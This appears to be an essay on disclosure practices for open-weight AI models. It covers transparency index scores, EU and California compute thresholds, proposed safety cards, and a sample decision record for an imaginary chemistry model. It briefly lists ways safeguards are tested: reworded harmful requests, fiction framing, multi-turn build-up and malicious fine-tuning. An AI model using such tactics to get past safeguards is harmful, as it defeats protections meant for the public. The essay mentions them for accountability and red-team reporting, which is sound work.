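The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, five of which had open-weight flagship models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research team's own summary, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. The scores for four groups of questions show where the differences lie:

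| Developer | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 60% | 60% | 88% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 20% | 63% | 0% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% | 50% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 32% | 37% | 69% | 43% |

The release scores are high partly because the questions are easy. Two of the eight are about publishing terms of use and a change log, and all 13 companies publish both. Only one question covers risk thresholds, the levels at which a company would do more testing or hold a model back. Seven companies disclosed theirs, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek would probably earn that point now, because its December 2026 policy sets conditions for publishing weights.

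Companies disclosed more about capability than about risk. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits. They also note that companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest. A business that builds a model into its product takes on some of the risk, so it has a reason to ask for evidence. That could help explain why IBM and AI21 Labs disclose more than the other three open-weight developers.

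The scores also depend on how much work a company put into the Index. Companies could reply to their first scores, and their replies raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't submit reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged, so a harder test may explain some of the fall. The Index covers only flagship models. OpenAI's score is for o3 and Google's is for Gemini 2.5, both closed models, so the Index doesn't show what the companies disclosed about gpt-oss or Gemma.

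Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that all of them still lacked the data recipe needed to count as open source. Without that recipe, outsiders can't check a developer's claim to have filtered out dangerous material. Developers can publish more, as a Swiss public consortium did when it released its model's weights, data and training code.

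### What the law makes public

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, to decide which models need the most scrutiny. For a language model, a common estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters active at a time, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the base of its R1 model. So 6ND is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

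| | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models | Since January 1, 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes a systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations |
| Other condition | None | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| What developers must publish | A summary of the training data | How they assess and reduce catastrophic risks |

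The EU also requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, but it doesn't require developers to publish it. Developers can meet this duty by following a code of practice, which only encourages them to consider publishing the information. Of the five open-weight developers in the Index, only IBM had signed the code.

Developers who release a model under a free and open source license don't have to document it for other companies if it stays below the systemic-risk threshold and they publish information about its architecture and how to use it. Chae and colleagues say a model card can often provide this information. Developers must still provide a summary of the training data.

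Many open-weight developers therefore fall outside the stricter rules. AI21 Labs' 2024 figure was 6 × 10²³ operations, far below both thresholds. A model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would also fall below both, and an open source license would qualify it for the EU exemption. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. Most people who fine-tune models use far less compute than any of these companies. California also exempts developers with lower revenue from its main duties, even if their models exceed the compute threshold.

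Chae and colleagues concluded that California's law didn't apply to most open-weight models, because only a few closed models were known or projected to exceed its compute threshold. Newer open models may exceed it, but outsiders often can't tell. Of the companies in the Index, only IBM and Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, disclosed the compute used for their final training run.

California's law can help outsiders connect evidence to action, because they can compare a company's decisions with what it has published about how it handles catastrophic risks. But neither law requires developers to publish the options they rejected or what they gave up for safety.

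### Safety cards

Chae and colleagues propose that developers publish a safety card alongside each model. The card starts with basic facts about the model and its intended uses, then covers its ancestry. The developer would list the base model and any other model whose output was used as training data or whose answers the new model was trained to imitate. A new model can pick up refusals and biases from another company's model through such training, even if it contains none of that company's weights.

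The next part of the card would cover alignment training, which shapes how a model responds to requests. For each stage, the developer would record whether the feedback came from people, another AI model or both. If an AI model judged the answers, the developer would also name it and report how many of its judgments people had checked.

The developer would then report how the model behaved when someone made a harmful request directly, reworded it, presented it as fiction or built up to it over several messages. The card would include the size and date of the test and who or what judged the answers. It would also cover the effort needed to bypass the safeguards and anything the developer hadn't tested. Standard benchmark scores would be optional. Anyone who modified the model would have to update or replace the card, because the original results may no longer apply.

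The proposal would mainly help with missing evidence. It includes a date for the next review, but not the developer's reasons for publishing the weights, what result would have stopped publication or how much the safeguards reduced capability. Some of its many checkboxes would also reveal little. For example, a tick next to "Evaluated for demographic bias" doesn't show what the evaluation found.

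### Decision records

Software teams can record the reasons for an important design choice in an architecture decision record, a short text file usually stored with the code. The programmer Michael Nygard popularized a version in 2011 with a title and sections for context, decision, status and consequences. If a team later changes its mind, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

An open-weight developer could do the same for a release. Here is a record for an imaginary lab that is about to publish Heron, a language model for chemistry students:

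| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Publish Heron's weights on March 2, with no access gate |
| Context | Schools want a model they can run offline, but some chemistry texts explain how to make toxic gases |
| Options | A: train on everything and publish. B: remove the texts on toxic gases and publish. C: train on everything and offer only a hosted service |
| Rule, set on January 10 before testing | Don't publish if a maliciously fine-tuned version scores more than 5 points above the best open model on our dangerous-chemistry test |
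| Evidence | After the same fine-tuning, A scored 61, B scored 34 and the best open model scored 36 |
| Choice and reason | B, because A broke the rule and schools couldn't use C offline |
| What we gave up | The score on harmless toxicology questions fell from 71 to 64 |
| Who decided | The research director, after a vote of four reviewers. One preferred C |
| Kept private | The test questions and the removed texts, which an outside tester has seen |
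| Next review | September 2, or sooner if someone reports a new attack |

The lab gave up 7 points on harmless questions to reduce the dangerous score by 27, and it kept the weights open. A researcher could classify this tradeoff without guessing. People could also dispute it, for example because the rule compares Heron with other open models and so would allow increasingly dangerous releases as those models improved. The lab might have had reasons it didn't record, such as hoping to sell other products to schools, but readers would at least have a definite claim to question.

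### Objections and replies

Keeping such records takes time. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report for the Index. The records may also go unread. Chae and colleagues cite research finding that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that people who build on models have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. But the developers Tang and colleagues studied had that skill, and one still found model cards too long, while others got little response to their ethics sections. The proposed nine-section safety card could have the same problem. Shorter records would be better. A lab could record only the choices that affect safety, and someone who only compresses a model could write one line saying they haven't tested the new version.

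A written admission of risk could also become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer that trained on copyrighted data has good reason to stay silent, and a new template won't change that. But if a company tested its model carefully, a dated record could help show that it acted responsibly. If the legal risk is still too high, the company could show the record to an auditor in confidence, though the public would then have to rely on the auditor.

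Some details could help attackers. The safety card has a field for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards, and a precise answer would give attackers instructions. Developers can instead publish the type of attack and how often it worked, and give the rest to outside testers. A general description needn't weaken security. Eight companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Publishing a release rule is safer still, because an attacker could learn almost nothing from it about how to misuse the model.

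Companies could also fill in every field without telling readers anything useful. Chae and colleagues call the appearance of safety without the substance "safetywashing". They argue that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card, use policy and license all have to agree. That is a weak safeguard if one company writes all three. Requiring claims that other people can prove wrong would be more useful. For example, anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune both Heron and the best open model, then use their own dangerous-chemistry test to check whether Heron does no better. They wouldn't need the lab's permission or its private test questions. To check how much capability the lab gave up, however, they would also need the unfiltered version, which the lab considers too dangerous to publish.
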